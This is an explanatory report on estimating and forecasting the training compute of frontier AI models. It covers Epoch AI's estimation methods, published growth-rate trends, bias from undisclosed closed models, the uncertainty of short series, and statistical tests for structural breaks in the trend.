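# Forecasting the Training Compute of Frontier AI Models from Short and Broken Series across Developers

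## Training compute and the short record of it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. A modern model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, mostly text cut into short pieces (tokens), and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, added up over the whole run. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Because the totals are so large, researchers write them in powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP means 5 × 10^26, or a 5 followed by 26 zeros. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a different quantity with a similar name.

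Much of the interest in forecasting training compute comes from its link to what models can do. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. The European Union's AI Act also attaches duties to models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. But forecasters have little data, because a leading developer trains perhaps one or two very large models a year, and most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they used. Forecasters must extrapolate from a handful of estimates per company, some of them uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

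### What the number covers

AI developers use their chips for much more than training the models they release. Researchers first run experiments to find out which designs work, generate synthetic data, and train models that nobody outside the company sees. The final training run starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. It continues with post-training, in which developers refine the network with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led to good answers. Once the model is on sale, it also uses compute to generate each reply to a user, a process called inference.

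Forecasters usually use "training compute" to mean the compute for the final training run alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same definition, counting pre-training and post-training together, and estimated the share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 per cent of about 5 billion dollars. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent, respectively. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between 5 and 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. Final runs probably account for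 a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

A company can multiply its chips without a similar increase in the compute used for its largest training run. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large developers putting much of their compute into experiments before they commit to a long and expensive run. It also describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a smaller model than xAI's Grok 4.

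A model's recorded compute also depends on where the line is drawn between the two stages of its final run. Under the rules in *Estimation*, the manual for Epoch AI's database, a model's total includes the compute for pre-training and for any pre-trained model it incorporates, while compute for fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) goes in a separate column. Staff rely largely on the developer's description to decide what counts as fine-tuning. This hardly matters for older models, but if post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the choice changes the total by a factor of two.

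### Estimating a single run

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI enters the reported figure. Otherwise it has two main methods.

One is to count the operations from the design of the network and the amount of data:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, which adds four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the parameters act on any given token, N is the number of active ones.

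The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, had 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × 2.13e8 × 7.5e9 ≈ 9.6e18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0e18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers, because a lookup requires no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8e18. In the largest models, these tables hold a small share of the parameters, so the formula is more reliable.

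The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves after delays in memory and in the network between chips. OpenAI stated that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100's theoretical top speed is 1.25e14 FLOP per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. With utilisation of 0.3, the run comes to 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25e14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

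Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware method nearly always requires a guess about utilisation. It estimates that utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower memory and connections, and much less for reinforcement learning. Chip-hours become less reliable for estimating operations as reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run.

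For some closed models neither method is available, so Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Epoch AI produced its estimate of 1.6e25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus this way and labelled it low-precision.

The database gives each entry a confidence label that stands for a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label puts GPT-4's training compute between 7e23 and 6.5e26 FLOP, and the upper end is above every estimate in the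 database. This interval is probably too wide, because the label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), which may not be compute.

### The log-linear trend

Training compute has grown by multiplication, so forecasters work with its logarithm. The standard model is a straight line,

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

with t the release date in years. A straight line in the logarithm means constant percentage growth. The logarithm also suits the errors, which come as factors: a threefold mistake is the same size on this scale for a model of 1e22 FLOP as for one of 1e26. On an ordinary scale the two or three largest models would decide the fit almost alone.

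The slope b is growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ b, or about 3.6 ÷ b. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives the growth in training compute of frontier language models since 2020 as 5x a year, 0.7 OOM a year, and a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
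|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 16x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 64x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 125x |
| 7x | 0.85 | 4.3 months | 343x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1,000x |

Forecasts based on similar growth rates diverge quickly. After three years, forecasts that assume 4x and 5x growth a year differ by a factor of about two, which is within the error of a good estimate of a single model's training compute. Forecasts that assume 5x and 10x differ by a factor of eight over the same period.

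### The public record

Nearly all work on the subject draws on Epoch AI's database, which holds more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. The entries come from papers, press releases, news reports and a weekly automated search, and Epoch AI says the list is incomplete. Most entries are irrelevant to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when released. The dashboard figure of 5x a year covers the top five language models, so the two Epoch AI pages define "frontier" differently.

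The long series looks rich. Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to 428 notable models released since 2010, and published the list with names, dates and developers. "Notable" covers models that were widely cited or used, set a record on a benchmark, or mattered historically, so the list includes small academic systems alongside GPT-4. Only 23 of the 428 reach 1e25 FLOP, and thirteen developers share them. For the five best-known American developers the tally, up to the newest row in September 2025, is this:

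| Developer | Models at or above 1e25 FLOP | Release dates, first to last | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | March 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4.5, 2.1e26 |
| Anthropic | 3 | March 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3e25 |
| xAI | 3 | August 2024 to July 2025 | Grok 4, 5.0e26 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | December 2023 to February 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 |
| Meta | 2 | July 2024 to April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (preview), 5.2e25 |

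Even these small counts overstate how much information the data contain. OpenAI's four models include GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whose compute estimates differ by 5 per cent, so the pair is little help in estimating growth. Google DeepMind's two models came out ten weeks apart, and the list has no later large model from the company. Releases are also irregularly spaced, with gaps between OpenAI's models ranging from about six months to more than nine.

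Some developers also started late. Anthropic's first row dates from July 2023 and xAI's from November 2023, while Google's rows go back to 2012. xAI's training compute grew from 2.9e24 FLOP for Grok-1 to 5.0e26 for Grok 4 in twenty months, a factor of about 170. A newcomer can grow that fast while it catches up with its rivals, but extrapolating from its short series would project the same growth after it has caught up.

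Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest published estimate of training compute. A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. This figure is partly an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. At the H100's usual peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, that many hours allow at most 8.8e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would require utilisation of about 57 per cent, which is above the normal range, unless part of the run used a lower-precision number format with a higher peak speed.

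Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a little about their models late in 2026. In December, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many had used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released that year, so the largest ones may have used more. A forecaster can use this ceiling to rule out a range but cannot plot it as a data point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) recounts that in November OpenAI had published its base models' perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Perplexity depends on data and training methods as well as on compute, so outsiders cannot convert it into FLOP.

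### Which models are missing

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether each of 62 AI systems had a public estimate of training compute. The evidence runs to 12 August 2026, and the estimates come mainly from Epoch AI. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release of 2026 in the sample.

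Overall coverage was 43 out of 62, or 69 per cent, but this average hides the pattern. Costa chose the systems for their importance and for a planned analysis of compute against capability, and lists four known omissions. Costa also warns that the percentages describe only this collection, so 19 out of 27 is not an estimate for closed models in general. Sampling is a less likely explanation for the blank in 2026, because Epoch AI's own record holder for training compute dates from July 2025.

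The split between open and closed models follows from how compute is estimated. Releasing a model's weights reveals its number of parameters, and if the developer also states the number of training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. For Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP. A developer that doesn't release its weights can withhold both numbers.

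Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can see, and not on the missing value itself. If gaps in the compute data depended only on a model's date and whether its weights are open, an analyst could repair the trend by using closed models with known compute to estimate the compute of other closed models from the same period. Costa's sample has no closed models with known compute for 2026. The chance of a gap also very likely depends on the amount of compute, because a company that has just paid for an unusually large run has a commercial reason to keep quiet about it, while a company that wants to advertise a new data centre has a reason to disclose it. Costa concludes that disclosure varies with access, developer and date, and that treating the gaps as random would turn companies' publishing habits into a statistical assumption.

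If the frontier is defined as the top N models, leaving models off the list can lower the Nth-largest value but never raise it, so the visible frontier lies at or below the true one, errors in the estimates aside. When the gaps come late, as they do here, the visible frontier flattens and the fitted growth rate comes out too low. A reader who didn't know that models were missing might infer a collapse in training compute from the end of Epoch AI's list of 428. The models after Grok 4 include Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, all below 5e24 FLOP, and the last is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5e25, a thirty-third of Grok 4.

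A trend for the typical large model, or for one developer, can instead be too steep if companies disclose compute mainly when the number is impressive, because the remaining data points are then the largest runs. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is some evidence for this, since it implies that many capable recent models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores can also make the slope too steep. Developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of a newer one. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting only to models of similar efficiency, which assumes that a closed model's efficiency is roughly known. Epoch AI also notes that models far behind the frontier are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. Small recent models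 are therefore underrepresented, which steepens the line in a fit to all notable models.

### How little a short series can tell

Suppose that none of these biases existed and each estimate were right on average. A short series would still give a vague growth rate. In an ordinary least-squares fit, with independent errors of equal size, the variance of the estimated slope is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

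where σ is the typical scatter of the models around the line, in OOM, the t_i are the release dates and t̄ is their average.

Suppose a developer releases five models, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 years, and their scatter around the trend is 0.3 OOM, a factor of two. The squared distances from the average date of 1.5 years add up to 5.625, so the standard error of the slope is 0.3 ÷ √5.625 = 0.126 OOM per year. Fitting the level and slope to five points leaves three degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter, so a 90 per cent interval extends 2.35 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.64. That is 0.30 OOM per year. If the fitted growth is 5x a year, or 0.70 OOM, the interval runs from 0.40 to 1.00 OOM, or roughly 2.5x to 10x a year. The data are therefore consistent with doubling times anywhere from under four months to nine months.

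Adding models narrows the interval, but lengthening the span narrows it more. Ten models over the same three years would give an interval of about 3.3x to 7.6x, while five models over six years would give about 3.5x to 7x. A forecaster who drops the older models because they suspect growth changed recently is left with fewer models and a shorter span. Five models within eighteen months give an interval of 1.3x to 20x.

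A scatter of 0.3 OOM is also optimistic. Epoch AI's "Confident" grade means a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 3 either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 OOM from estimation error alone. Real variation in how large a model the developer chose to train adds to that. For "Likely" estimates the standard deviation is about 0.6 OOM, and with five of them the interval for growth again runs from about 1.3x to 20x. Errors that all the models share do less harm. If Epoch AI has assumed too high a utilisation for every model from one developer, the whole line is too high but its slope is unaffected.

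The first and last models affect the fitted growth rate most. In the five-model example, overestimating the last model's compute by a factor of ten raises the fitted growth from 5x to about 9x a year, and underestimating it by the same factor lowers the growth to 2.7x. The same error in the middle model leaves the growth rate unchanged. Missing data affect the growth rate in the same way. Replacing the last model with one that used 1/33 of the compute, the gap between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, lowers the fitted growth from 5x to about 2x a year.

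Growth estimates from a short period are uncertain even when they draw on many models. Epoch AI fitted a trend to only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024. There were dozens of them, but they ranged from small research systems to Gemini Ultra, and the 90 per cent interval for growth in training compute was 1.5x to 11.8x a year.

Uncertainty about growth compounds in a forecast. Two years at 2.5x a year multiplies compute by about 6, and two years at 10x a year multiplies it by 100. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the five-model interval therefore gives a range of 3e27 to 5e28 FLOP after two years. The range for an actual model would be wider, because the starting figure is uncertain and a new model will not fall exactly on the trend line.

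## One growth trend fitted to the whole field

Most forecasters start from a line fitted to models from the whole field, because a handful of models from one developer leaves the growth rate very uncertain. Published growth rates for that line range from about 2x to more than 11x a year. Much of the spread comes from which models and years the analysts included.

### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez gave an early estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They plotted 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. They chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. On their fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5x a year, and the compute used in the largest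 run grew more than 300,000-fold over the period. They aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, but gave no uncertainty interval for the growth rate.

The 300,000-fold figure depends on AlphaGo Zero, and later estimates of that system's training compute are far lower. Epoch AI's list of 428 notable models gives 6.5e20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times the compute used for AlexNet. The largest run before 2018 on that list is GNMT, a 2016 Google translation system, at about 14,000 times AlexNet. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero may have fallen because the definition of training changed, since the system used most of its compute on simulated games that generated its data.

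*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952, chosen by criteria much like those for notable models. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Across the 98 systems from 2010 to early 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, or grew 4.4x a year. The researchers also separated out a small group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute doubled only every 9.9 months. They cautioned that the slower growth might be noise because the group had so few models.

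When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, roughly matching OpenAI's result. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or growth of 4x to 19x a year. Even with five years of data, the interval included a rate a third as high as OpenAI's.

Training compute for the 62 models from AlphaZero onwards doubled every 4.5 months. A single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone, because the line for the earlier models ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the line for the later ones starts at about 5e19, a twentieth of that. Leaving out the very large models reduces the drop to a factor of five. Here too, the slope depends largely on the systems near the ends of a short window.

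Sevilla and Roldán updated the analysis for Epoch AI in 2024, with 333 estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. Training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models, 5.3x for frontier models (the running top ten), and 9.5x for notable language models since June 2017. They recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for forecasts. The later list of 428 models, which runs to September 2025, gives 4.7x a year in its results table but 4.4x in the text above the data.

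Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x for the November 2026 dashboard's rate of 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes a sample of the same kind, made up of language models that ranked in the top five by compute among language models when published. Removing those from before 2020 left 42 models.

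| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 compute-heavy results | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone systems | 2010 to early 2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 very large systems | September 2015 to early 2022 | 2.3x | 1.6x to 3.0x (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x (90%) |
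| Epoch AI, 2024 | Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top-five language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x (90%) |

### What the intervals cover

The intervals from 2022 and 2024 come from a method called the bootstrap. For the 4.1x figure, Epoch AI drew 333 models at random from the 333 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. It then fitted a line to the new sample and recorded the slope. It repeated this process 1,000 times, and the middle 90 per cent of the slopes ran from 3.7x to 4.6x a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each model's compute by a random factor between a half and two in every round, to allow for errors in the estimates.

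The bootstrap shows how much the slope would vary if the sample had happened to include different but similar models. It can't correct for a type of model that is missing from the database, and it treats the definition of the sample as fixed.

A forecaster can also know the growth rate of notable models to within about 12 per cent and still predict the training compute of a particular model poorly. Epoch AI tested its trend lines by fitting them to nine tenths of the models and predicting the rest. For notable models the mean squared error was 3.27, a typical error of about 1.8 OOM, or a factor of more than 60. For the running top ten it was 0.74, a typical error of about a factor of 7.

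### Where the frontier begins

In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues called a system "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for systems published within two years of it. They had first picked out the large systems by eye and then found a threshold that matched their choice. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32 and lengthened the estimated doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, a small change given the width of the intervals.

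In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this rule with the running top ten, which it considered simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the older rule gives growth of 3.7x a year (90 per cent interval 3.4x to 4.0x) and the top-ten rule gives 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). Over three years, the lower rate multiplies training compute by about 50 and the higher rate by about 150.

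Part of the difference probably comes from the growing number of models. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations selects about the top 22 per cent of each period, however many models there are. The top-ten rule selects a fixed number, so as more models come out each year, the ten largest make up a smaller share of them and lie further above the average.

A rough calculation shows that this effect could be large. Epoch AI's list of 428 models has five from 2010 and 54 from 2024. The largest of five random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 54 about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM, the largest model would pull about 2 OOM further ahead of the average over fourteen years just because there were more models. That would turn growth of 4.1x a year in the average model into about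 5.7x in the largest. The calculation assumes independent models and constant scatter, so it shows only that the effect is big enough to matter. The largest runs did grow that fast, but keeping up that rate may require the number of models to keep rising as well as each developer to keep scaling.

The choice of N matters much less. For every N from 5 to 20, Epoch AI found growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. In a separate analysis of frontier models since 2018, it found growth of 4.2x a year, with no statistically significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one or two models near the cut-off. They can't reveal errors that affect every N alike, such as those from missing closed models or the growing number of entries.

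*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted only models with at least 10 per cent of the previous record holder's compute. Under this rule, one very large run raises the threshold for every later model, whereas under the top-ten rule it takes up only one of the ten places. Lohn found that growth among these models was slowing, but noted that the trend for all models might be smoother. Testing that would require a dataset representative of all models, which a list of notable models is not.

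A line fitted to all models above a fixed compute threshold will usually rise more slowly than the frontier, because new models can keep entering at the bottom. Epoch AI, for example, now calls any model above 1e23 FLOP "large-scale". In 2020 such a model was at the frontier, but by 2025 the group ranged from 1e23 to 5e26 FLOP.

### What a top-N trend hides

Choosing models by their compute and then measuring how compute grows is selection on the outcome. The rule excludes every model that falls well below the line, so the remaining points lie close together and the fit looks tight. The smaller error for the running top ten is partly a result of this selection, so it doesn't show that developers' decisions are easier to predict at the frontier.

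Whether a model counts as record-setting also depends on which other models are in the sample. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to record-setting models because a few outliers would probably dominate them. Their sample had seven record-setters from late 2015 to early 2022, including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Excluding those two raised the count to nine, because four later models, including GPT-3, became record-setters in their place. The doubling time fell only from 8.5 to 7.5 months, but the share of variation explained by the trend line rose from 66 to 93 per cent. With the AlphaGo models included, the interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

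One training run can also appear several times. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used 2.5e24 FLOP. Google then built Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM from it, and their totals of 2.5e24 to 2.7e24 FLOP include PaLM's compute. In October 2022 these four models were four of the top five language models on Epoch AI's list. A bootstrap that draws models one at a time treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Drawing whole model families would avoid this but leave fewer units to draw from.

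If every developer trained smaller models for two years, the record for training compute would level off rather than fall, but a line fitted to the models that enter the top ten would keep the same slope because it would gain no new points. On the list of 428, the tenth-largest model in September 2025 was xAI's Grok-2, at 3.0e25 FLOP. None of the seven models listed after Grok 4 reached that level, so the top ten gained no members after July 2025.

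The dashboard's figure may have the same limitation. Epoch AI says that compute among top-five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth would take about 5.7 years, from January 2020 to autumn 2025. If growth had continued at that rate until November 2026, the total would have been about 60,000-fold. Both published figures are rounded, but they suggest that the 5x rate describes growth up to 2025, with little evidence about the year after.

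The developers and the kinds of model also change along the trend line. All five models from 2010 on the list of 428 came from universities, and four of them were vision systems. By September 2025 the ten largest came from six companies, and all were language models or systems that handle language alongside images or sound. No single organisation grew along the whole line, so its slope combines the growth of individual developers' runs with the replacement of small academic groups by companies that could pay for far larger ones. The field has grown at broadly the same rate as a few large companies, which is evidence that the changing mix isn't the whole explanation, but that comparison requires the companies' own series.

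### Catching up with the frontier

Like a newcomer such as xAI, a whole group of models can grow faster than the frontier until it catches up. If the group starts a factor G behind and draws level after T years, its average growth over that time is

$$\log_{10} g_{\text{group}} = \log_{10} g_{\text{frontier}} + \frac{\log_{10} G}{T}$$

where each g is a yearly growth factor. The second term disappears once the gap has closed. A group that starts 100-fold behind a frontier growing at 5x a year, and catches up in three years, grows at about 23x a year on the way and at 5x afterwards.

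OpenAI's early GPT models are an extreme case. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8e19 FLOP. ResNeXt-101, a vision model released a month earlier, used 8.7e21, about 480 times as much. When GPT-3 came out in May 2020, it was the largest model of any kind on the list, at 3.1e23 FLOP. Compute grew about 17,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in two years. A factor of 480 of that growth was catching up with the vision model, and the remaining factor of 36 was growth in the largest run.

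This catch-up growth explains much of the 9.5x annual growth in training compute for notable language models. Epoch AI got 10x a year when it fitted a single line to the running top ten language models since June 2017, so restricting the sample to the largest models did not remove the effect. When Epoch AI allowed the slope to change, the estimate of recent growth fell to 5.0x a year, with the change around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared.

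The start date probably adds to the contrast. Epoch AI began the series in June 2017 because the Transformer came out that month and because Epoch AI had only 21 estimates for earlier notable language models. GNMT, an earlier language system, used 6.6e21 FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-1's compute. Starting the series after GNMT and including the first small Transformers lowers its starting level, which makes the early growth look steeper.

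Training compute grows almost 860-fold in three years at 9.5x a year, compared with 125-fold at 5x. The lower rate is the better starting point for language models at the frontier because they have no gap left to close, although the 2024 data give only a rough estimate of it. Epoch AI gave an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x, labelled 90 per cent in the text and 80 per cent in the summary table, and accepted that growth of up to 7x a year was consistent with the evidence. The newer figure has a narrower interval of 4x to 6x, but both intervals come from models that ranked among the largest when they appeared.

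## Tests for a break in the trend

A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. A kink changes only the slope, while a jump also shifts the level. A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that growth has changed. Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth for the largest language models fell from 10x to 5x a year once it allowed a bend around 2020, but some of the improvement in fit could have come from chance. Tests for a break estimate how often chance would produce an improvement in fit at least as large as the observed one if the growth rate had stayed constant.

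### When the date is known

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst names a date before looking at the data, then fits one line to the whole series and separate lines to the models before and after that date. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

Here n is the number of models, S₁ is the sum of squared distances from the single line, and S₂ is the same sum for the two separate lines. The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second level and a second slope), and n − 4 is the degrees of freedom left after fitting four parameters. A large F means the second line removed much more scatter than two extra parameters normally would by chance.

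Suppose that ten models came out a year apart, with this training compute:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ FLOP | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 25.9 |

A single line gives growth of 4.5x a year and S₁ = 2.31. Separate lines for the first five and last five models give 10x and 3.2x a year, with S₂ = 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. The test statistic is F = (1.51 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.80 ÷ 6) = 5.6. If growth were constant and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 5.14 (the critical value) only 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore rejects constant growth at the 5 per cent level, but only narrowly (p = 4.2 per cent), even though the annual growth factor fell by two thirds.

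### Searching for the date

*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) treats an unknown break date as the usual case in practice. The standard approach is then to calculate F at every permitted date and take the largest value. In the invented series, requiring at least three models on each side of the break leaves five possible dates, with F-values of 2.9, 4.9, 5.6, 4.4 and 0.9.

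The largest of five values is more likely to exceed 5.14 by chance than a single value chosen in advance. The false-alarm rate would stay close to 5 per cent if the five tests were nearly identical, but could approach 25 per cent if they hardly overlapped. A cautious correction is to require significance at the 1 per cent level at each date, which raises the threshold to 10.9. By the same reasoning, the p-value for the invented series lies between 4 and 21 per cent, so the evidence for a break is weaker than it first looked.

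*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) credits Richard Quandt with proposing the search in 1960 and Donald Andrews with developing the general theory in 1993. Andrews worked out how the largest statistic behaves in large samples when there is no break. The table below uses the corrected values from *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) for a model with two parameters that may change. Those values are for the Wald statistic, which here is twice F, so the last column shows half of each value.

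| Dates searched | 5% critical value, Wald form | As an F-value |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 5.97 | 2.99 |
| Middle 40% of the sample | 10.34 | 5.17 |
| Middle 70% | 11.72 | 5.86 |
| Middle 90% | 12.80 | 6.40 |

These critical values are too low for ten models. For a known break date, the large-sample value is 2.99, but the exact value for ten models is 5.14. The five dates in the invented series span the middle 40 per cent of the sample, for which the table gives a critical value of 5.17. An analyst who used the table would therefore wrongly conclude that the test statistic of 5.6 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

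### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss a slowdown in growth that later reverses, because no single date separates a fast period from a slow one. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for finding several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared distance between the data and the lines fitted to each segment, subject to a minimum segment length.

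Trying every combination of break dates quickly becomes impractical, but many combinations share segments. A series of n models has at most n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, or 55 for ten models. An algorithm can therefore fit each segment once and use the stored results to find the best combination. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests for one additional break at a time and stops when the improvement is no longer significant. Casini and Perron warn that this procedure can stop too early, and recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a limit of five, which is usually enough.

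In many regressions, an analyst can look for breaks one at a time, finding the most important one and holding its date fixed while looking for the next. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result by Yang that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend, so the dates have to be estimated together. For a series of ten models, two breaks would mean estimating eight parameters (two dates, plus a slope and an intercept for each of three lines).

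### Comparing shapes of growth

Epoch AI compared four shapes in 2024. Besides a straight line, a kink and a jump, it tried hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising so fast that the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Its main criterion was the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln(S/n) + k \ln n$$

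S is the sum of squared distances from the fitted curve and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better, and only differences between curves matter. In the invented series, the break lowers the first term by 10.6. It adds three parameters (a level, a slope and a date), each of which adds ln 10 = 2.3, so the net difference is 3.7 in favour of the break. Lohn treated differences below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong. BIC therefore weakly supports a break that the search test leaves in doubt. The penalty treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, although choosing the best date gives the curve more opportunities to fit noise than choosing a slope does. Casini and Perron report simulations in which sequential tests found the number of breaks more reliably than information criteria did.

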